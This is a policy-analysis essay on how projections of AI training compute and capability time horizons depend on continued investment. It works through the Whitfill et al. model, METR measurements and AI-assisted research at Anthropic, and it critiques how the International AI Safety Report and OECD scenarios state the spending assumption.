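If spending on the largest training runs stopped growing now, their computing power would grow 3x to 10x over the next four years, compared with about 400x if the current trend continued. The effect on AI capabilities is less certain. In a model by Whitfill and colleagues, some milestones arrive four to seven years later. But that model leaves out AI systems that do AI research, and these already seem to be speeding up progress at one laboratory.

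### Level spending

If spending stays level, training compute grows only as fast as the number of operations a dollar buys, which grew between 1.3x and 1.8x a year on the 2025 figures. Over four years, that would multiply training compute by 2.9 to 10.5, compared with 410 at the trend rate of 4.5x a year. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a training run four years later would use 1.4–5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with level spending, compared with 2 × 10²⁹ if the trend continued. A tenfold increase, which now takes about 18 months, would take between four and nine years with level spending.

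The table uses the newer rate of about 1.4x a year for several spending paths, including one that is faster than the trend.

| Spending on the largest run | Growth in compute, per year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 4x a year, like Anthropic's whole compute budget | 5.6x | 980x |
| Grows 3.5x a year, the recent trend | 4.9x | 580x |
| Grows 1.7x a year, like hyperscalers' capex | 2.4x | 32x |
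| Grows 1.4x a year, the low end of forecasts for 2027 | 2.0x | 15x |
| Stays level | 1.4x | 3.8x |
| Falls by half, then stays level | 0.7x, then 1.4x | 1.9x |

A projection can fail even if spending keeps growing. If laboratories' budgets grew only as fast as the hyperscalers' budgets, the largest training run would grow 32x in four years, about one-eighteenth of the growth the trend implies.

The world's installed capacity would slow more gradually, because old chips keep running while new ones arrive. If the computing power of newly bought chips has been growing 2.5x a year, and spending then levels off while operations per dollar keep improving 1.4x a year, installed capacity still grows 1.8x in the first year and 1.5x in the fourth, assuming no chips retire. After four years it is seven times as large, compared with 39 times if the earlier trend had continued. Even if buyers halved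 their spending and kept it there, capacity would quadruple over the same four years. A forecast of how much AI the world can run is therefore more likely to hold if spending slows than a forecast of the largest training run.

### What would delay the slowdown

Data centres that were already funded would keep opening for a year or two after companies stopped increasing their budgets. A slump would probably also make computing cheaper. The contract rent for an H100 was $1.70 an hour in October 2025, and a dollar bought roughly 60% more time at that price than at the $2.74 renters were paying a year later. A laboratory that still had money could use lower rents to keep growing.

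Laboratories can also give their largest runs a bigger share of the world's chips. At the growth rates in Epoch AI's 2025 report, the largest run's share would rise from about 2.5% to 100% in about five and a half years. If spending levelled off as in the example above, capacity would grow more slowly, so the share would reach 100% in a little over three and a half years.

In practice, the limit is much lower than 100%. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If OpenAI had put its whole 10–15% into a single run, that run would have been four to six times as large as one using 2.5%. This increase equals about one year of growth on trend, and it would have left OpenAI no computing power for its customers or experiments. Tripling the length of a run also helps, but it makes up for only about nine months of growth.

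Laboratories could also free up chips by serving customers more efficiently. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6x, so the same amount of compute did about 1.8 times as much work for customers. If demand were flat, laboratories could move over 40% of the chips that serve customers to research and training. So far they have had little chance to do this, because demand for tokens has grown much faster than supply.

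Together, these buffers could keep the largest training run on trend for a year or two after spending levels off. A forecaster who tracks only the largest run could therefore miss the start of a slowdown.

### From computing power to time horizons

Many forecasts of AI capabilities extend the trend in time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates these horizons by giving AI agents more than a hundred software tasks and fitting a curve of success rate against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. When agents complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than a person would.

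From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and computing power also grew exponentially. Whitfill and colleagues worked out how horizons would grow if computing power grew more slowly.

In their first equation, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A:

**Y = F(A × C)**

If a better algorithm gets the same result from half as many operations, A has doubled. The second equation describes how quickly algorithms improve, where E is the compute that researchers use for experiments:

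**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

The exponent λ determines how much faster algorithms improve when researchers can run more experiments, and β determines how much harder new ideas are to find as algorithms get better. Whitfill and colleagues leave out the number of researchers because they assume that progress depends mainly on having enough compute to test ideas.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This rate stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If experimental compute starts growing more slowly, algorithms keep improving at nearly the old rate for a while. But because ideas are getting harder to find, the rate then falls to λ/β times the new growth rate of experimental compute. In the model this takes months, so Whitfill and colleagues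 leave the delay out.

The growth rate of A × C is the sum of the growth rates of A and C. If experiments and training each get a fixed share of a laboratory's research compute, both are proportional to the growth rate of the total. The time horizon then follows it too:

**growth rate of time horizon = k × growth rate of research compute**

Both growth rates were roughly constant until 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that k is constant. For k to stay constant, F must be a power law, meaning that doubling A × C always multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

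OpenAI's compute has grown about 4x a year. Half that rate, on a logarithmic scale, is 2x a year. If growth slowed to that, the length of tasks AI agents can complete would double every fourteen months instead of every seven. Over four years, it would grow 11x instead of 116x. An agent that can do ten-hour tasks today would reach tasks that take a person less than three working weeks, instead of about seven working months on the current trend.

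The next table applies the same formula to other budgets, assuming that a dollar buys a third more computing power each year, as OpenAI's figures imply.

| Growth in a laboratory's spending, per year | Growth in its compute, per year | Doubling time of the horizon | Growth in the horizon over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x, Anthropic's recent pace | 5.3x | 6 months | 310x |
| 3x, OpenAI's recent pace | 4x | 7 months | 116x |
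| 1.5x | 2x | 14 months | 11x |
| Level | 1.3x | 34 months | 2.7x |

Growth of 1.5x is in the middle of the range that forecasts imply for industry-wide capital spending in 2027. A laboratory whose spending grew only as fast as the industry's would therefore be close to the halved case.

Moving chips from experiments to the largest run doesn't help much in this model. In one of their checks, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training runs use a tenth of research compute. A laboratory that raised this to half could make its largest run five times bigger, which would keep the run on trend for about a year. But it would have much less compute for experiments, so its algorithms would end up around 40% worse than otherwise. Overall, the horizon would become only about 1.6 times as long.

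### How well does the model fit?

If F is a power law, then plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models built with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes, trained with different amounts of compute but nearly the same methods.

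Whitfill and colleagues gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level and fitted one common slope to all 30 data points. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The line flattened a little for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same data, which left the biggest model with less than the ideal amount for its size. When they adjusted for this, the R² rose to 0.949.

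The fitted slope is 0.454, so doubling a model's training compute without changing its algorithms makes its time horizon about 37% longer. If λ/β is 0.95, as Whitfill and Anson Ho estimate in separate work, k is about 0.89. OpenAI's research compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, which implies a k of about 1, reasonably close to the first estimate.

But two model families are a small sample, and most time horizons in the test are estimated from other benchmarks. Only the Llama models were tested on METR's tasks, and less carefully than METR normally tests models. The same approach gives a central estimate that algorithms improve 3.5x a year, but the 95% interval runs from about 2x to 37x.

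A slowdown would delay AI progress more if each further gain takes more compute than the last. Whitfill and colleagues tried a version of their model with this assumption, and it fitted the data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. In that version, a slowdown delays AI's ability to do one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

### What OpenAI's spending plan would imply

Whitfill and colleagues also applied the model to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that after 2030 OpenAI's compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate, and that operations per dollar would improve as they had since 2018. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that.

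An AI system that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. One-week tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by only about two years. The easier milestones are delayed less because AI reaches them mostly while compute is still growing quickly.

OpenAI's plan may be out of date, since it predates the company's October 2025 deals with Microsoft and AMD. If it was too low, like most spending plans from 2025, the delays would be shorter. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, which suggests no early slowdown. But the forecast doesn't have compute growth slowing until about 2028, so events in 2026 can't confirm or refute it.

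### Horizons have been growing faster

Time horizons have recently grown much faster than the paper's trend of doubling every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's chart showed a doubling about every four months before its latest update. That is 8x growth a year, compared with 3.3x when doubling takes seven months. An early-2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons* (2026), puts the recent pace higher, at 10x a year.

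In the model, if k is constant, going from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time would require OpenAI's compute to grow about 11x a year instead of 4x. But its fleet of chips grew only 3.7x in 2024 and 4.4x in 2025. So either something besides total research compute sped up progress, or the two doubling times aren't comparable.

Part of the difference may come from the test. METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January and didn't retest models from before 2023, so it can't compare the old and new growth rates over the whole period. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

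Another explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. Laboratories at first used little compute for it, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. If that is right, some of the recent pace came from a shift that laboratories can't repeat, and the seven-month trend is the better starting point for a long forecast.

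If the four-month doubling time would otherwise persist, halving compute growth would lengthen it to eight months. The horizon would then grow 64x in four years, far less than the 4,096x expected from a four-month doubling time but fairly close to the 116x that forecasters expected from the old one. A forecaster who overestimates compute but uses the old doubling time could therefore be about right by accident.

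METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of how long they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Slower growth would delay milestones and also make their dates less certain, because an error of that size shifts a date by about eight months when horizons double every seven months and by 17 months when they double every fourteen.

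Long tasks are the hardest to measure. The January set had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the others take. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A one-month task takes around 170 hours of work, about ten times that limit.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models do worse on tasks that need judgment. When the models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Time horizons mostly describe work that a computer can check automatically, and a forecast based on them applies only partly to other work.

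### Can AI researchers make up for missing compute?

Whitfill and colleagues rule out what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without more computing power. Epoch AI also expects better algorithms to depend on more computing power, but calls this a key uncertainty and says capabilities could improve faster than it predicts if computing power isn't the bottleneck.

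The strongest evidence against the assumption comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

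Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. If that is roughly right, progress in algorithms depends on more than the supply of compute, and Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithms omits an important factor.

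Their paper includes a version with human researchers, which gives labour two-thirds of the weight in research and experimental compute one-third. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6x a year. In this version, halving compute growth cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because compute still contributes through both experiments and training, and because staff grows slowly.

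AI could make effective research labour grow much faster. By the same formula, if compute growth fell from 4x to 2x a year, AI would have to multiply researchers' productivity by about four every year to keep horizons on the seven-month trend. If spending stayed level, the multiple would have to be nearly ten every year, or almost a hundred over two years.

How much AI has raised researchers' productivity so far is disputed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the increase from METR's result. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute, so if better algorithms alone doubled the pace of progress, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, labour must have grown by the square of that speedup,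 or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra puts the total increase at perhaps 10x. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x.

Kwa (2026) reaches a much lower minimum. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concludes that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree.

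Even a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity would make up for only about one year of level spending, or a year and a half of halved compute growth. After that, AI would have to keep raising productivity just as quickly. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that extra labour can replace compute without limit, when researchers need some chips to test their ideas.

Two replies to METR suggest that the gain from AI is smaller than it looks. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that compute for experiments has grown too. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, a laboratory has a strong reason to buy more chips to test them. In his model, doubling labour makes research about 46% faster, doubling experimental compute makes it about 37% faster, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. Once he accounts for the extra chips,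 AI explains less than half of the acceleration.

The other reply appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread that the blogger still adds to. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak to explain that jump. Anthropic's models showed no jump at the time, so nostalgebraist suspects that the same jump reached Anthropic a year later. METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4x when it includes models from all developers, which fits this account, though METR gives two other possible reasons for the lower figure.

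If either reply is right, more of the progress depends on computing power. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's case is stronger than the public evidence shows, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The result was also higher than some forecasters expected. Ryan Greenblatt, whose model Tadepalli uses, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

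Whitfill has since turned to the feedback that the 2025 paper left out. A July 2026 piece by Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, listed in METR's *Notes*, discusses *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on when AI progress would keep accelerating by itself. In a very rough calibration, this happens if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes researchers more than 15% more productive. The paper calculates that a claimed fourfold increase in their productivity from AI, which it calls very likely an overestimate, would mean only 9% per point. Cotra's 10x would mean about 15% per point, roughly the threshold, if it had come from the same rise in the index. But the index had risen further by November, so the true figure would be lower.

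Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how much computing power mattered. METR also studied Anthropic while the company's supply of chips was growing. Anthropic's compute bill rose almost fivefold in the year to September 2026. METR's evidence doesn't show what Anthropic's AI systems could achieve on a flat budget.

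## How should a scientific assessment state the investment assumption?

A scientific assessment should say how much spending a compute projection needs right beside the projection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written for policymakers with advice from more than 100 experts, warns that companies may cut their investment, but the warning comes four pages after its main compute figure.

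### Two figures for 2030

The first key point in the chapter "Capabilities by 2030" is that AI investment should grow significantly and that the training compute of the largest models "could grow 125-fold by 2030", with enough energy, chips and data available to allow this. The main text says that this compute has grown about 5x a year. If that continues until 2030, the largest models could use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's.

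The second figure is 24 times the first, and the chapter doesn't explain the difference. It also gives no reference for the 125-fold figure and never repeats it in the main text, so readers can't check where it came from.

Bengio and colleagues base the 3,000-fold figure on Epoch AI's dashboard of trends and a 2024 Epoch AI article. The article's title gives the growth rate as 4–5x a year. Five years of growth at 5x comes to about 3,100-fold, but at 4x only about 1,000-fold. Epoch AI's newer estimate for language models supports the higher rate.

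The chapter also states that compute can keep growing at current rates until around 2030, citing the dashboard and Epoch AI's 2024 feasibility analysis. That analysis tested growth of 4x a year, not 5x, and found that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be possible by 2030. Whether 3,000-fold growth stays within that limit depends on the starting point, and the chapter says only that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Starting from 10²⁶, 3,000-fold growth gives 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 1.5 times the limit. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶, it gives 1.5 × 10³⁰, 7.5 times the limit.

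Bengio and colleagues list investment among the constraints that these analyses considered, but the 2024 study did not fully examine whether anyone would pay for such a training run. A reader could easily conclude that researchers had examined whether funding would be available and found no problem.

The two figures imply very different amounts of spending. The chapter puts the cost of a current frontier run at about $500 million. Suppose that both figures cover five years and that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year.

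| Growth in training compute over five years | Growth in spending on the largest run, per year | Cost of the largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 125-fold | 1.9x | $12 billion |
| 3,000-fold | 3.5x | $280 billion |

The chapter expects the next generation of models to cost $1–10 billion each, so a $12 billion run would not be far above that range. A $280 billion run would take more than a third of the $720–740 billion that the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend on everything in 2026. The 125-fold projection could therefore still hold after a slowdown in investment that would make the 3,000-fold projection far too high.

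### Where the chapter mentions the risk

The chapter discusses the investment risk under the heading "What bottlenecks might slow down progress?" It describes the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI as a bet on uncertain returns. If the revenue doesn't come, companies "may sharply reduce scaling investments", and the 5x yearly growth in training compute would slow substantially. Progress would then depend more on better algorithms.

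Bengio and colleagues raise the risk again under "Evidence gaps", where they write that it is unclear whether capital expenditure can keep pace with the demands of AI development. They describe the problem well.

But policymakers who read only the key points won't learn this. The second key point is that technical limits or a lack of energy could hold back progress "despite large investments", which assumes that the investments will be made. Another is that capital may become harder to obtain, but only after 2030. The executive summary of the whole report gives shortages of data and energy as examples of what could slow progress, but doesn't mention a shortage of money. Naming energy, chips and data beside the 125-fold figure may make this worse, because readers may assume the list is complete.

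The chapter also recommends that policymakers monitor tests of AI on real-world tasks, the rate of innovation in algorithms and the appearance of new capabilities. None of these indicators would show that companies were running out of money or losing their willingness to invest.

The chapter cites announced plans, including $65 billion from Meta and $500 billion from OpenAI, as evidence that the trend will continue. Meta's figure covers only 2025, while OpenAI's covers several years. Announced investments can also shrink, as Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI did around the time the assessment came out.

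### The 2025 edition, its updates and the UN panel

The first edition, from January 2025, was more general about the future. It said that capabilities could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly" and that evidence supported each possibility, according to *Final report of the IPCC of AI*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. In that summary, experts disagreed mainly on a technical question, whether models would keep improving predictably as developers used more data and compute.

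The team updated that edition twice before the 2026 one appeared. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single yearly report couldn't keep up with the field. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) dealt with safeguards and risk management. The 2026 edition came out in February, before Anthropic published its accounts and technology shares fell in the autumn, so an update on investment alone would now be useful.

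Bengio also co-chairs a scientific panel that the United Nations set up in 2025. The executive summary of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) attributes part of AI's recent progress to investment in computing power. It then projects that AI agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks, "if this rate of improvement continues". Readers have to infer that this condition includes continued investment.

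### The OECD's four scenarios

The safety report includes four scenarios for AI in 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), contains the full versions.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Possible role of investment |
|---|---|---|
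| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, with much human help | Falls drastically, or stays high while technical limits stop progress |
| Progress slows | Do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Declines, or grows too slowly because returns disappoint |
| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks that might take people a month | Keeps funding larger training runs |
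| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | May grow even faster |

Hobbs and colleagues state the dependence on money more clearly than the safety report does. They write that larger training runs will need high investment, that this investment depends on continued economic returns, and that these returns are uncertain because customers may not value the new capabilities enough. They also write that investment could rise faster than expected.

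But investment is one of several possible causes of each scenario, alongside technical limits, public caution and government policy. All four scenarios are judged plausible, but none is given a probability because the evidence is judged too weak. Policymakers therefore can't tell from these scenarios how likely a fall in investment is, or which scenario a given fall would lead to.

How long a stall lasts also depends on its cause. The paper compares a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which stopped rising around 1960 because drag increases steeply near the speed of sound. A stall caused by a financial crash could end much sooner. American railway construction boomed again eight years after the crash of 1873. A government that expected a permanent plateau might dismantle its AI safety programmes just before progress resumed.

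The paper's estimates of capabilities in 2030 don't follow from any level of spending either. It starts from current task lengths and doubling times to calculate how long a task AI agents could complete in each scenario. In "progress stalls", the length doubles once more and then stays there. In "progress slows", each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in "progress accelerates", each takes 10% less time.

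These numbers could be linked to investment. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 30% longer, the fourth takes about 15 months. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, a doubling time of 14 months corresponds to a laboratory whose compute spending grows about 1.5x a year. The OECD could have said roughly how much investment would have to slow to produce "progress slows", at least under that model. Readers could then have compared the scenario with companies' actual budgets.

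The paper's spending evidence also would have needed an update within a year, in this case because its figures were too low. As a reason to doubt that progress will slow, the paper cites a forecast that the five highest-spending US companies would invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026 combined. They will probably spend about $1.1 trillion.

Other governments use scenarios in a similar way. *AI Scenarios 2030* describes its scenarios as tools for exploring uncertainty, not as predictions. GO-Science, the UK government science office that published it, hopes that departments will adopt the scenarios as a shared baseline. If that baseline omits an important condition, many departments may plan without considering it.

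### How climate and budget projections handle conditions

Climate scientists can calculate how much the world will warm for a given amount of emissions, but they can't predict how much coal people will burn in 2070. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) therefore gave separate results for five emissions scenarios in its 2021 report. Its best estimates of warming from the late 19th century to the end of this century ranged from 1.4 °C in the lowest scenario to 4.4 °C in the highest. Each result is labelled with its scenario, so it is hard to quote 4.4 °C without mentioning the scenario. The IPCC also gave a likely range of warming for each scenario, which keeps uncertainty about the climate separate from uncertainty about what people will do.

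The IPCC didn't assign probabilities to the scenarios themselves, which caused problems because readers often supply their own when an assessment gives none. Many studies treated an earlier high-emissions scenario as "business as usual", although it assumed a very large increase in coal use. In its 2021 report, the IPCC noted that researchers now considered emissions that high unlikely.

AI assessments have a stronger reason than climate assessments to give probabilities. Governments can influence emissions, so a range of emissions scenarios partly shows them the results of their own choices. They have much less control over how much Amazon or Google invests, so they need to know how likely each spending path is to decide what to prepare for.

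The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses the budget for the US Congress, relies on a single explicit condition in its baseline, which generally assumes that current tax and spending laws stay the same. In January 2025, the CBO therefore assumed that many of the 2017 tax cuts would expire at the end of the year, as the law then required. In July, Congress extended most of them in a law that the CBO estimated would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years.

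The January baseline was a poor prediction. But the CBO had stated its assumption, so readers knew what would make the numbers change, and Congress could use the baseline to measure the cost of the new law.

AI spending has no equivalent of current law to use as a baseline, since companies can change their budgets at any time. The closest substitute is level spending, which is easy to define and calculate. Few people expect spending to stay exactly level, but this baseline would show how much of the projected growth in computing power comes from better chips and how much depends on larger budgets.

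### A projection rewritten

The safety report's sentence about 3,000-fold growth would need several changes for an edition in early 2027. Only four years would then remain until the end of 2030, so growth of 5x a year would come to about 600-fold. The passage could read as follows.

> The training compute of the largest AI models could grow about 600-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030 if developers spend about 3.5 times as much on their largest training run each year. Compute has grown about 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval: 4x to 6x), mostly because developers have spent more. Four more years of 3.5x growth in spending would raise the cost of the largest run about 150-fold, from $1 billion to $150 billion, for example. This is unlikely unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Some evidence suggests that spending will keep rising quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic earned five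 to six times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and companies spent far more in 2026 than most forecasters expected. But the largest cloud companies' spending has grown only about 1.7x a year, forecasts for 2027 imply 1.4x to 1.6x, and these companies increasingly need money from lenders and shareholders. If spending on the largest run stays level, its compute will grow only about fourfold by the end of 2030. If spending halves and stays at that level, compute will roughly double. If spending grows 4x a year, compute will grow about 1,000-fold, provided that suppliers can deliver enough chips and power. We will review this projection in February 2027.

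Only the first paragraph needs to be in the key points. The figures for other spending paths are calculated assuming that operations per dollar keep improving by about 1.4x a year. They would change if, for example, memory became much cheaper.

An assessment that assumes level spending should state which kind of spending it means. Epoch AI's 2025 projection uses the purchase price of the computing cluster, whereas the passage above uses the cost of the chip time in a single run. A developer that stops buying larger clusters can still train for longer on the one it has. In the median projection, operations per dollar improve 1.3x a year and runs, which began at about 100 days, become 13% longer each year. With a constant cluster budget, compute would therefore grow about 1.5x a year, or nearly fivefold over four years.

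The passage combines measurements with forecasts, so an assessment could add a table that separates them.

| Type of statement | Example | Main reason it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Training compute has grown about 5x a year since 2020 | Developers publish little, so researchers have to estimate it |
| Forecast | Large cloud companies will spend 1.4 to 1.6 times as much in 2027 as in 2026 | Companies can change their plans, and similar forecasts for 2026 were far too low |
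| Feasible | Chips and power would allow a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 | Suppliers may expand more slowly or more quickly than expected |
| Conditional | Compute will grow 600-fold if spending grows 3.5x a year | Operations per dollar may improve at a different rate |

This separation also shows that 600-fold growth conflicts with the 2024 study. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, such growth would lead to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 50% more than the study judged feasible. The largest runs at the end of 2026 may already be bigger than Grok 4's, which would widen the gap. Developers would therefore need not only the money but also more power and chips than the study expected to be available.

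### What to watch, and when to review

An assessment can tell readers in advance which evidence would change the projection. The thresholds below are rough, but they apply in both directions.

| Indicator | Latest figure | Sign of faster growth | Sign of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | $720–740 billion for 2026 | Over $1.25 trillion for 2027 | Under $900 billion for 2027 |
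| Anthropic's compute cost per dollar of revenue | $0.58 | Below $0.48 | Above $0.72 |
| Price of renting an H100 for an hour | $2.74 | Above $3.02 | Below $2.12 |
| Demand for hyperscalers' bonds | Orders for 4.6 times the amount Microsoft offered | Large sales at stable interest rates | Companies cancel sales or pay much higher rates |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | Doubles every seven months | Doubles in under six months | Takes over a year to double |

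The capex thresholds take the recent trend into account. Spending above $1.25 trillion would mean growth of more than 1.7x, while $900 billion is about the most the four companies are likely to bring in from their own operations. Anthropic's ratio fell from $0.72 in the first quarter of 2026 to $0.48 in the second. The owner of an H100 recovers its full cost in three years at a rent of $3.02 and in five years at $2.12.

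Rents and bond sales can change within weeks. The capacity of the largest data centre mostly reflects decisions from a year or two earlier, so it may keep growing after companies have started to cut back.

No single indicator is enough. Higher memory prices, for instance, could push capex above $1.25 trillion without giving companies much more computing power. A fall in rents could mean demand is weakening, but it would also make training cheaper for any laboratory that still had funding. If several indicators cross their thresholds in the same direction, the authors should review the projection early.

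Mid-February 2027 is a sensible date for the first review, because the large cloud companies normally announce their spending plans in late January or early February. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could use the result in its next annual report, which is due in time for a meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*. Longer gaps between reviews are risky, because a projection based on companies' plans from August 2025 would have been badly out of date a year later.

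A shorter horizon may also be justified. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* covers only 36 months, partly because capability gains and investment affect each other and the uncertainty compounds. By that standard, a projection made now should stop at the end of 2029. Many policies need projections for 2030 and beyond, but an assessment could at least state that its projection for the last year is much less certain than its projection for the first.

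### Would this bury the reader in conditions?

A compute projection rests on dozens of premises, too many to list in a readable summary. The key points need to include only those that could plausibly fail before 2030 and would change the result a great deal if they did. For the 125-fold figure, Bengio and colleagues could have added the eleven words "if spending on the largest training runs nearly doubles every year".

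Researchers can find out which premises deserve this treatment by changing one input at a time. When Epoch AI did so, the budget mattered most for the size of the largest training run, but the total number of models and the way developers divide compute among them mattered more for the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. An assessment that projects the number of models should therefore put a condition other than the budget first.

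### Is investment really a separate premise?

A scientific assessment should state the assumption of continued investment separately from the assumption that AI capabilities will keep growing. The two are linked, because investors pay for AI expecting it to improve. *The tension between AI and productivity*, a working paper on the costs of AI, points out that earlier "AI winters", periods when funding dried up, followed a lack of technical progress. But the paper adds that investment could dry up this time because returns don't justify the costs, even if the technology keeps improving.

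OpenAI discontinued its GPT-4.5 model even though the model had improved about as much as expected from its extra training compute. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models may not always bring a proportionate economic gain. Competition could limit laboratories' gains on a larger scale if it forced them to cut prices and left customers with most of the benefit from better models. Higher interest rates could also reduce investment without making any model worse.

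The link between AI progress and investment affects how forecasters should combine probabilities. For illustration, suppose they think there is an 80% chance that capabilities keep improving quickly and a 60% chance that spending stays on trend. If the two were independent, the probability of both would be 48%. But if spending has a 70% chance of staying on trend when capabilities improve quickly, and 20% when they don't, the probability of both is 56%. An assessment should therefore estimate how likely continued investment is if AI keeps improving, instead of treating the two as unrelated.

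### Do scientists know enough about markets?

Computer scientists have no special skill at predicting capital spending, but they implicitly predict it whenever they present an extended compute trend as the expected outcome. The safety report explicitly states in its first key point that investment should grow significantly. Presenting investment as a condition of the projection requires less knowledge of markets, because the authors only have to calculate how much spending the projection needs.

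Assessment writers can ask people who study investment whether the money will come. The IPCC's emissions scenarios, including their estimates of future coal use, come largely from researchers who model energy and the economy rather than from atmospheric physicists. The economist Daron Acemoglu is already a senior adviser to the safety report. The OECD employs many economists, but it chose its nine interviewees for their knowledge of computer science or robotics, and none of the eight questions it asked them was about investment.

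Financial experts would still often be wrong. Most of their forecasts for 2026 were much too low, and some of their next forecasts may be much too high. An assessment should therefore present their probabilities as rough judgments, record how accurate their earlier ones were, and include results for level and falling spending even if the experts consider both unlikely.
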